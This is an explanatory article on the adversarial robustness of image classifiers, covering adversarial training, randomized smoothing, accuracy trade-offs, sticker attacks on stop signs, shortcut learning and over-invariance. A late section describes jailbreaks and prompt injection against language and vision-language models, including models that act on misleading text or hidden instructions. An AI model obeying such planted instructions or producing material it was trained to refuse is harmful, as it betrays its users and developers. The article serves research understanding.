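In each training step for the leading CIFAR-10 network, the program takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each one while keeping the network's parameters fixed. The attack is projected gradient descent with a random start, ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. If the attack cuts the probability that the network gives "cat" for a picture of a cat from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.1 to about 2.3. The program then keeps the altered picture fixed, with "cat" as the correct label, and calculates how each parameter affects the loss of 2.3. It shifts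 all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, discards the altered images and moves on to the next batch. It can't reuse the altered images because the update may have changed the network's weak points.

If the ten steps had found the worst possible change, the gradient at the altered image would be the right one for lowering the worst-case loss. The search only approximates that change, so the quality of the attack limits how well the training works. The leading network also used a variation called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs for the original and altered images differ. A weight sets how much this penalty counts relative to accuracy on the original images.

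An experiment in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) shows how much the limit used in training matters. Durgule trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes, and attacked each version with 20 steps of projected gradient descent from three random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.1 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.2 |
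|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks were almost equally robust at a limit of 0.1, but at 0.2 one of them lost almost all of its robustness. Durgule also recorded how the loss rose during each attack, to see whether this showed more than the attack's result. The average loss curves of the two networks were very similar, and Durgule concludes that such curves do not reliably show how robust a network is. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the curves come from attacks with a limit of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar. Neither the curves nor robust accuracy at 0.1 predicted the difference at 0.2. Durgule found a clearer difference between the networks in the number of attack steps before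 they first mislabelled each image.

Robust accuracy is also an average over images, and protection can vary a lot between them. A network with a robust accuracy of 50% resists every attack that researchers tried on half of the images, while at least one attack succeeds on each of the others. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, studied the weakest spots by creating some deliberately. They took 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, all probably close to the boundary between two labels, and gave each the most plausible wrong label. After adversarial training, they took the images whose wrong label the network had learned and searched for a change of up to 8/255 that would make it predict the right one.

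With Mądry and colleagues' kind of training, the search succeeded on 91.10% of these planted images, or canaries, while an ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the network had labelled correctly. More than 60% of the canaries flipped back within half the permitted change. The two success rates aren't directly comparable, because the canaries were mislabelled and near a boundary by design, and everything else the network had learned about cats and dogs favoured their true labels. Recovery rates ranged from 64% to 91% across three training methods with robust accuracies between 49.8% and 52.7%. These rates cover somewhat different sets of images, because the networks had learned between 67% and 98% of the wrong labels. Still, the experiment shows that networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can differ a lot in how they treat images near a boundary, which are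 the ones an attacker would look for.

### Guarantees from random noise

Researchers can try to escape the contest between attacks and defences by proving that no permitted change will alter a network's answer. Mangal and colleagues explain that checking this exactly is NP-complete for neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods may fail to certify an image that is safe, so they give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. For one small CIFAR-10 network in the ranking, its developers proved a robust accuracy of 32.24% and AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. That network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

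Randomized smoothing is a method that works with much larger networks. To classify a photograph, a program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each and lets the network label them all. The label with the most votes is the answer. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If a share *p* of noisy copies, more than half, would get the winning label, then no change to the photograph with a Euclidean length below

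*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With *σ* = 0.25, the guaranteed radius *R* is 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree and 0.58 if 99% do. It falls to zero as the vote approaches an even split.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. However complicated the network is, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with the winning label on one side. No other arrangement of labels lets an attacker change the result with a smaller change to the photograph. If a share *p* of the cloud is on the winning side, the centre of the cloud is *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the boundary, and more than half of the copies still get the winning label until the change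 has moved the centre that far.

The program has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. The sampling is slow, and Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test such methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

The guarantee is also narrower than it may seem. It applies to the vote and not to the original network, whose answer to a single image may be as easy to change as before. Each image needs its own calculation. The guarantee covers changes of limited Euclidean length, but does not address rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. It also doesn't mean that the label is right, since a stable wrong answer gets a certificate too. A picture of static could be certified as a digit if the network assigns that digit to most of its noisy copies.

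The certified radius can also be small. In Jung and Szyller's tests of smoothing on CIFAR-10 with *σ* = 0.25, the average certified radius for ordinary images was about 0.45. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of √3072 × 8/255 = 1.74, so a radius of 0.45 covers changing every value by only about 2/255. For the canaries, the average radius was 0.06, so the guarantees covered very little. They did hold, since Jung and Szyller found no misleading images inside a certified radius.

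### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. Where the two had exactly the same design, the robust network was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, under maximum-change limits. Bunzel also reports larger gaps against the best ordinary network of any design, but these partly reflect that network's better design and additional training data.

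Researchers dispute whether some loss is unavoidable. Mangal and colleagues name Tsipras and colleagues (2018) among those who have argued that accuracy and robustness may inherently conflict. To illustrate, suppose a classifier has to tell pandas from gibbons, and one bold cue, which no permitted change can alter, is right 95% of the time. Another 10,000 cues are faint. Each has an average value of +0.04 for pandas and −0.04 for gibbons, but varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them is almost useless alone. Their sum averages +400 for pandas and −400 for gibbons, with a standard deviation of only 100. A classifier that goes by the sign of this sum makes about one mistake in 30,000.

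If an attacker can change each cue by 0.08, the pandas' total drops from +400 to −400, and the classifier is wrong almost every time. To be robust, it must ignore the faint cues and rely on the bold one, which lowers its clean accuracy from over 99.99% to 95%. No other way of using the faint cues would help, because an altered panda's faint cues look just like a real gibbon's.

Andrew Ilyas, one of the researchers who studied such cues in real networks, gave Communications of the ACM a similar explanation for the drop in accuracy. He said adversarial training forces a network to ignore information that would help it classify images. But he thinks the lower score may be a more realistic estimate of performance if the aim is for networks to recognize images as people do.

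Mangal and colleagues reply that there is no trade-off in theory if images with different correct labels are always far enough apart. If an attacker can't alter a panda image and a gibbon image until they match, some function labels both correctly, along with every altered version within the attacker's limit. The invented case doesn't meet this condition because its two classes overlap after the attacker's changes. Photographs seem to meet it much better, since a person can usually still see the panda in the altered picture. But proving that a perfect classifier exists doesn't show how to train one, and training methods so far have left the gaps in Bunzel's comparison.

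Better training methods have raised robust accuracy only slowly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on the same small network, so network size doesn't affect the comparison. On CIFAR-10, a method from 2020 gave 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy, while one from 2025 gave 82.27% and 50.75%. The much larger gains at the top of RobustBench came mostly with bigger networks and millions of extra generated training images.

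### Computing costs and the limit near 90%

Each of the ten attack steps needs its own gradient calculation, so a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Attacks that need less computation save time, but partway through training the network may become good at defeating them while losing its resistance to stronger ones. This collapse doesn't show up in the training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided this collapse, with an average robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Only a slower method with several attack steps did better in that comparison.

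Bartoldson's team asked how far more computing could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss *L*, whose simplest form, for training images as good as real ones, is

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other values come from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The formula also predicted the losses for image generators that the team had not used to fit it.

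It showed that earlier record-holders had been too large for the amount of data they learned from. A network less than a third the size of the previous best of this type scored about one percentage point higher with the same amount of computing. A larger network, trained on 500 million images (counting repeats), reached 73.71%, which is still the top score in the ranking.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, no matter how much computing power researchers use. Matching the team's estimate of human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times what the record network needed, so the forecast goes far beyond the data and could easily be wrong. It also assumes the same kind of network and training, so a better method could change the forecast.

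To find out what made up the remaining 10%, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong after AutoAttack had altered them. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classified these altered images. The people were right on about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. The people did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions, so the changes had misled them too. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named by the label. On 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

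If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the limit of about 90% that the formula predicts, though the match may be partly luck. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. These figures depend on three raters who belonged to the team and on the untested assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attacks targeted the network, not the raters, so the results don't measure how robust people are. The invalid images are a problem for the test because it assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct answer, so a network could score 100% only by calling some pictures horses that people no longer see as horses.

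This makes the remaining gap smaller than the ranking suggests, but on the images that still showed the right object, the best network was about 17 points behind the estimate for people. No later entry in the ranking has overtaken that network.

### What robust networks respond to

Those deceptive horse pictures also look different depending on how robust the network is. An attack on an ordinary network usually adds what looks like faint noise. Faint noise no longer works on a highly robust network, so the attacker more often has to add part of another animal.

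The same difference appears in the gradient, which can be displayed as a picture where each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that pixel affects the loss. For an ordinary network, the picture tends to look like static. For an adversarially trained one, Tsipras and colleagues found that it often traces the outlines and main parts of the object. One reason to expect this is that a network that reacts strongly to a faint pattern has a high loss whenever the attacker reverses the pattern. Adversarial training weakens such reactions, which leaves the network relying on larger features that a small change can't erase, many of which people can see.

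*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research, more cautiously describes the internal representations of robust networks as "seemingly closer to our human intuitions" and says this still needs confirmation. Recognizable gradients show which parts of a picture affect the answer, but a network may respond to a dog's ears without grouping dogs as people do. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks they studied still confidently accept vast numbers of images as examples of a class when people would not. Training against small changes can also make networks too insensitive to larger ones. Communications of the ACM reports that Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team found that completely different images can lead a network to the same prediction, and that adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this than ordinary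 ones.

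## What researchers count as a failure

When researchers measure robust accuracy, they count every changed label as a failure because they assume the correct label has stayed the same. They disagree about whether this is the failure that matters, what causes it and what would fix it.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers used a search to design black and white stickers for a real stop sign. A human driver would still see a stop sign, but the targeted classifier gave it the wrong label the researchers had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. Mangal and colleagues cite this as an example of a stop sign that a self-driving car would mistake for a speed limit sign.

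| View of the misread sign | The error | The cause | The remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Someone makes a car drive through a junction | An attacker with a motive, and a car that relies on reading the sign | Make the whole car safe when it misreads or misses a sign |
| Worst-case error of generalisation | The classifier is wrong about a sign unlike those it learned from | Training that rewards accuracy on typical photographs | Train and test on harder inputs |
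| Shortcut | The classifier relied on something that merely went with stop signs in its training photographs | Training data in which the cue and the sign nearly always appear together | Separate the two in the data and in the tests |
| Mismatch with people | The classifier's label differs from what people see, or from what its designers intended | A classifier that groups pictures differently from people | Train it to use the features that people use |

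A researcher can hold several of these views at once. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against attackers and the gap between human and machine decisions among the common reasons to study the subject. But the views lead to different experiments, and an attack that is alarming under one view may be uninteresting under another.

### What a real attacker would do

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the definition that goes with the security view, in which an adversarial example is an input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". It doesn't have to resemble an ordinary input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and asked whether research on defences dealt with attacks that anyone would carry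 out. They found that well over fifty recent papers used much the same rules, allowing the attacker only a small change to a random image from a dataset.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) examines attacks on real products and finds no convincing case in which attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to match. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to the face-recognition camera. A banned visitor trying to get past both a camera and a guard has to look like an ordinary person, but doesn't have to match a particular photograph.

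The stop sign is no better an example. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars already have to allow for signs that blow over and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs.

Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench mislabels 6.3% of these images, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network listed there, so this attacker would need about 16 tries on average instead of 19. Robustness to small changes may not help much against large ones either. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was the best defended of its time, but its accuracy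 under attack fell to zero when Gilmer's team altered background pixels as much as they liked and left the digit readable. When the team instead drew random straight lines across the image, it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

Later tests on real cars support part of this criticism. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models sold in the United States against published attacks meant to hide a sign from the car's camera. They designed the stickers to fool publicly available sign-recognition models and relied on the attacks also working on the cars' own systems. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, so some cars were vulnerable. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

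One likely reason is that these cars keep a sign in memory once they detect it, until they have driven past. Suppose that stickers hide a stop sign from the classifier 90% of the time, and that the car checks 20 times as it approaches. If the checks were independent, the stickers would hide the sign all 20 times in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches. A fake sign that the classifier detects only 10% of the time would still register at least once in 88% of approaches. The real difference is smaller because successive video frames look alike. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less once they took the car's memory into account. A classifier's error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often the car makes a mistake.

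### The case for testing small changes

Mangal and colleagues argue that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. If a person can't see any difference between two pictures, there is no good reason for a classifier to label them differently, whether or not an attacker would exploit the error. They add that nobody can write down a general rule for when two pictures mean the same thing. A second network could be used to check, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. A limit on pixel changes is crude, but everyone can apply it the same way, and researchers can adapt the methods to other changes, such as rotations up to a set angle.

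Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended robustness to small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that it had, while Mangal and colleagues cite later findings that robustness to small changes can bring some robustness to other kinds of change. Goodfellow co-authored Gilmer's paper but disagreed with part of it. He thinks security depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, rather than on how many errors there are, and that researchers should weigh accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

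Other researchers want the work to continue, but with wider tests. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends studying attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender doesn't know about in advance. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considers the limit on the size of changes contrived and would rather look for new kinds of network that can also cope with visible changes.

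Gilmer and colleagues objected to claims about security and suggested that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning instead. The two sides mostly agree on that point. Knocking over a stop sign is a better attack than putting stickers on it, but it teaches researchers nothing about the classifier. A person can still read the sign with stickers on it, so the classifier's mistake is at least a clue to how it classifies signs.

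### Stripes that change the distance

Some failures happen without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes work by Sara Rampazzi's team on vehicles and robots that judge distance with two cameras side by side. A program finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, which is farther for nearer objects. With a repeated pattern, such as the stripes of a fence, several matches look equally good, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, so the program may pick the wrong one.

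Distance is inversely proportional to the shift. Suppose the back of a car is 20 metres away and its true shift is 40 pixels. If it has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a match that is one stripe out gives a shift of 50 pixels, and the car seems to be 20 × 40/50 = 16 metres away. In the Florida tests, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking.

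An attacker could do this on purpose, but Rampazzi points out that it can also happen naturally, which makes it a safety problem as well as a security one. The team found the same weakness in conventional distance-measuring algorithms and in AI models. The conventional algorithms follow matching rules that engineers wrote, so their mistake can't come from training data. The AI models may make the mistake for the same reason, which is that the two pictures are ambiguous if one looks only for matching patches. The researchers therefore changed how the programs handle repeated patterns, instead of just adding more examples of stripes to the training data.

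### Shortcuts

Networks can also learn shortcuts in training that make them fail without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position instead of shape.

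At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape worked no better than the other two on the training pictures. People expect a classifier to use it, but Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They therefore classify rules by which data they work on. Some fail even on the training data. Others work there but fail on new data of the same kind, because the network has memorized accidental details of its examples. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change so that the cue no longer appears with the object, while the intended rule still works on the changed data.

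The same thing happens with useful systems. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The hospital is a confounder, a common cause of two otherwise unconnected things, here the token and the share of sick patients. Dealing with confounders helps, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that it doesn't necessarily remove every shortcut.

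An attacker searches for inputs that a particular model gets wrong, whereas a shortcut causes mistakes on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with, such as a cow on a beach when the classifier has learned to look for grass. To find a shortcut, researchers need pictures in which the cue appears without the object or the object without the cue, and these may look nothing like the pictures an attack would produce. An attack can also exploit a shortcut, as when Lapuschkin's team pasted a source tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari and the classifier labelled it a horse.

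Geirhos and colleagues think that even changes too small to see work partly this way, by altering faint patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs. (A later explanation of small changes depends on these patterns, called non-robust features.) So the stickers may have misled the sign classifier by interfering with a cue it should never have relied on. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured how often the label changed, not which cue the classifier used.

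Mangal and colleagues call a classifier conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for the label. Their example of an unsound classifier labels a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture. In their view, any adversarial example proves a classifier unsound, because a meaningless change has altered its answer. That follows if the change really is meaningless, but it doesn't show how much else the classifier has learned. A network might use a dog's ears and muzzle in most pictures and also respond to a faint pattern that can outweigh them.

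### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

All the failures in the robustness rankings are due to over-sensitivity, where the model changes its answer although nothing relevant has changed. The opposite failure is over-invariance, where the model keeps its answer although something relevant has changed. For example, an over-invariant classifier might still report a stop sign after workers had replaced it with a speed limit sign.

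To define both, researchers compare the classifier *f* with an "oracle" *O*, which gives the correct label for any picture. In practice, the oracle is a person. For an original picture *x* that the classifier gets right, and an altered version *x*′,

- over-sensitivity means *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*)
- over-invariance means *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) while *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*)

The same image can be an example of over-sensitivity or over-invariance, depending on what it looked like before it was altered. Suppose people read the altered image as a 5 and a network labels it "3". If the original was a 5 that the network had read correctly, the network was over-sensitive to the change. If the original was a 3, the network was over-invariant.

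*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how extreme over-invariance can be. Most networks discard information as they process a picture, which makes it hard to see what they have ignored. Jacobsen's team built a network whose every step could be reversed. It turned an ImageNet photograph into a long list of numbers, used 1,000 of them as scores for the 1,000 classes and ignored the rest. The researchers took the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a new picture. The new picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The researchers could combine almost any scores with almost any visible content in this way.

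The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for the standard networks in the comparison. A search also produced similar pictures for a standard network that can't run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the usual logarithmic loss. Once a few features are enough to predict the label, this loss does not push the network to use any others. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that indicated the label. A standard network made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits, which lacked the pixel. In a second version, each digit class had its own background texture in training, but the test backgrounds were random. The error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

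Their remedy was a second classifier that predicts the label from the numbers the first one ignores. The loss rises when the second classifier succeeds, which pushes the network to move all its information about the digit into its scores. In the reversible network, this lowered the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The network still relied heavily on the pixel, since it got more than a third of clearly written digits wrong when the pixel was missing.

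### How curing one fault can worsen the other

The over-invariance described so far came from ordinary training. Jacobsen's *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that adversarial training makes it worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then measured the effect with human judges.

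Researchers tried to change MNIST digits into different digits while staying within the limits used in robustness tests. For each digit, a program shifted and rotated training images of other digits, found the closest match, and altered the original towards it. The program produced 100 altered digits for each kind of limit, and one of the researchers made another 50 for each by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

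When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, 21% of the program's changes and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. At a limit of 0.4, the success rates were 37% and 88%. All the judges gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unchanged digits. So a limit that many papers had treated as harmless allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

The researchers then tested the networks on only the digits that people now read differently. The table shows how often each network's answer matched the new human label. The network in the middle column was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, using a limit of 0.3, and Binary-ABS is another robust classifier.

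| Change made to the digit | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

Both robust networks did worse than the ordinary one in every row. They usually gave the original label, as their designers intended, although the picture no longer showed that digit. The exact percentages come from fairly few images, but the pattern was the same when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the less often the network agreed with people. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, so the problem also occurs at limits that aren't obviously too large.

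Mathematical guarantees don't solve this. Another team had proved that their network would give the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, which is a mistake when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

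A network can be trained to ignore changes to a picture below a size limit, but Tramèr and colleagues explain why no limit makes it ignore all harmless changes and still notice all meaningful ones. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 0.4. Moving the 3 one pixel to the left changes some pixel values by more than that, but it is still a 3. If the limit is below 0.4, the network may misread the shifted 3. If the limit is above 0.4, training teaches the network to call the 5 a 3. A measure of distance that always put pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things would solve this. But anyone who had such a measure could classify every picture by finding the nearest labelled example, so building it is as hard as solving the classification problem itself.

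A network can be this insensitive and still score well on the ordinary test because MNIST contains predictive cues that are hard to erase. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't affect it much. A network can thus be robust because it relies on a shortcut. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

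Whether a model's response counts as over-sensitivity or over-invariance depends on what people judge the picture to show. A limit on the size of the change only approximates that judgement. When the changes are large, researchers have to ask people what the picture shows, and people don't always agree.

### When the model reads correctly and still does the wrong thing

Models that handle both images and language can fail in a different way when they control cars and robots. They can read almost any text the camera picks up, but they have to obey some of it and ignore the rest. They should obey a stop sign but not a poster with misleading words on it. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) calls the failure to tell the two apart "trust boundary confusion". A model that reads every word on the poster correctly still fails if it acts on them.

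Much of the research has moved toward attacks that can succeed even when the model reads its input correctly. In a jailbreak, someone writes text that gets a language model to produce material its developer has trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for somebody else. A model that gives a useful answer to a dangerous request must have understood a good deal of it, but the developer has failed to control what it does.

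Success is much harder to define for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change is small and the label is wrong, and a program can check both. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expert knowledge can struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attacker may also be able to mislead the judge, and a defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without being secure. Researchers must also check that the model is still useful, because a model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every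 request.

Limiting the attacker is no easier. Limits on pixel changes make sense because the right label depends on the original picture, which must stay recognisable. A rule against producing harmful material applies to every possible input, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. Automated searches for attacks also work less well on text than on images, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger ones.

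Some researchers think the new task is simpler in one way, because the developer only has to prevent certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can give the same information in many forms, including as answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that most will still produce harmful material under some attack. Prompt injection is often easier to score, since a researcher can check whether the model sent an email that its user never asked for.

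Gilmer's team urged researchers to give up artificial rules and study what attackers do in practice. Researchers working on language models have largely done so, and so lost the simple scores those rules made possible. Rando and colleagues still see value in demonstrating a real danger even when nobody can measure it exactly. They recommend that researchers who want to understand why models fail return to narrow problems with a clear definition of success.

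## Why small changes mislead neural networks

Researchers disagree about why small changes mislead neural networks, and therefore about what a network has learned when it labels an altered photo of a panda "gibbon". It may have learned something true about photographs that people can't see, or the mistake may be an accident of that one network. Any explanation also has to account for why images altered to fool one network often fool others, and why networks trained to resist such changes tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

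### Linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that small changes mislead a neural network because, close to an ordinary image, it adds up many tiny changes much as a linear model does. On this view, the network has learned roughly which pixel patterns go with pandas and which with gibbons, but it keeps adding up the evidence linearly even for images unlike any photograph.

In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, repeated steps were far better than one step at producing a wrong label chosen in advance. If a network's scores were linear throughout the range of permitted changes, their slopes would be the same everywhere, and ten small steps would do little better than one large step. Salvatore and colleagues cite the success of repeated steps as a sign that the nonlinearity of a network's output matters.

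Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network is linear in patches, and its slope changes suddenly wherever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for finding the exact location of every such change along a straight line between two inputs.

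One example is a tiny network that takes a person's age and income and outputs a loan-approval score and an extra charge. Suppose the person's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The score stays at zero until the age of 23 years and 4 months, then climbs at a constant rate. The charge falls steadily until it reaches zero at 26 years and 8 months. The ten years therefore divide into three periods, and both outputs change linearly within each.

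When Sotoudeh and Thakur examined the regions around test images in this way, they rejected the linear explanation's central assumption for several networks. They also found much less non-linearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, and suggested that this might contribute to their robustness. This finding is evidence against the view that linearity is the problem, but it doesn't refute it, since a network whose output barely changes with its input is both linear and robust.

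These results don't contradict the arithmetic behind the linear explanation. Small changes to many pixels do add up, but they mislead a network only if it gives weight to patterns that a small change can reverse. Linearity doesn't explain why training would produce such weights.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the network uses those patterns because they help it classify images correctly. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 for one (say, pandas) and −1 for the other (gibbons). They scale each feature so that its average over all images is 0 and its average square is 1. E is an average over images and their labels, and Δ(*x*) is the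 set of changes that the attacker may make to image *x*.

- A feature is useful if E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ* for some *ρ* above zero, which means that it tends to be positive for pandas and negative for gibbons.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ* for some *γ* above zero, so it still points the right way on average after the attacker has done the worst possible to every image.
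- A feature is non-robust if it is useful but the attacker can push this worst-case average below zero.

By these definitions, each faint cue in the invented panda example from the discussion of clean accuracy is non-robust, because the attacker can lower its usefulness from 0.04 to −0.04. The bold cue is robust because the attacker can't change it.

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network has learned real regularities in photographs, including some that people don't notice, and training has not gone wrong.

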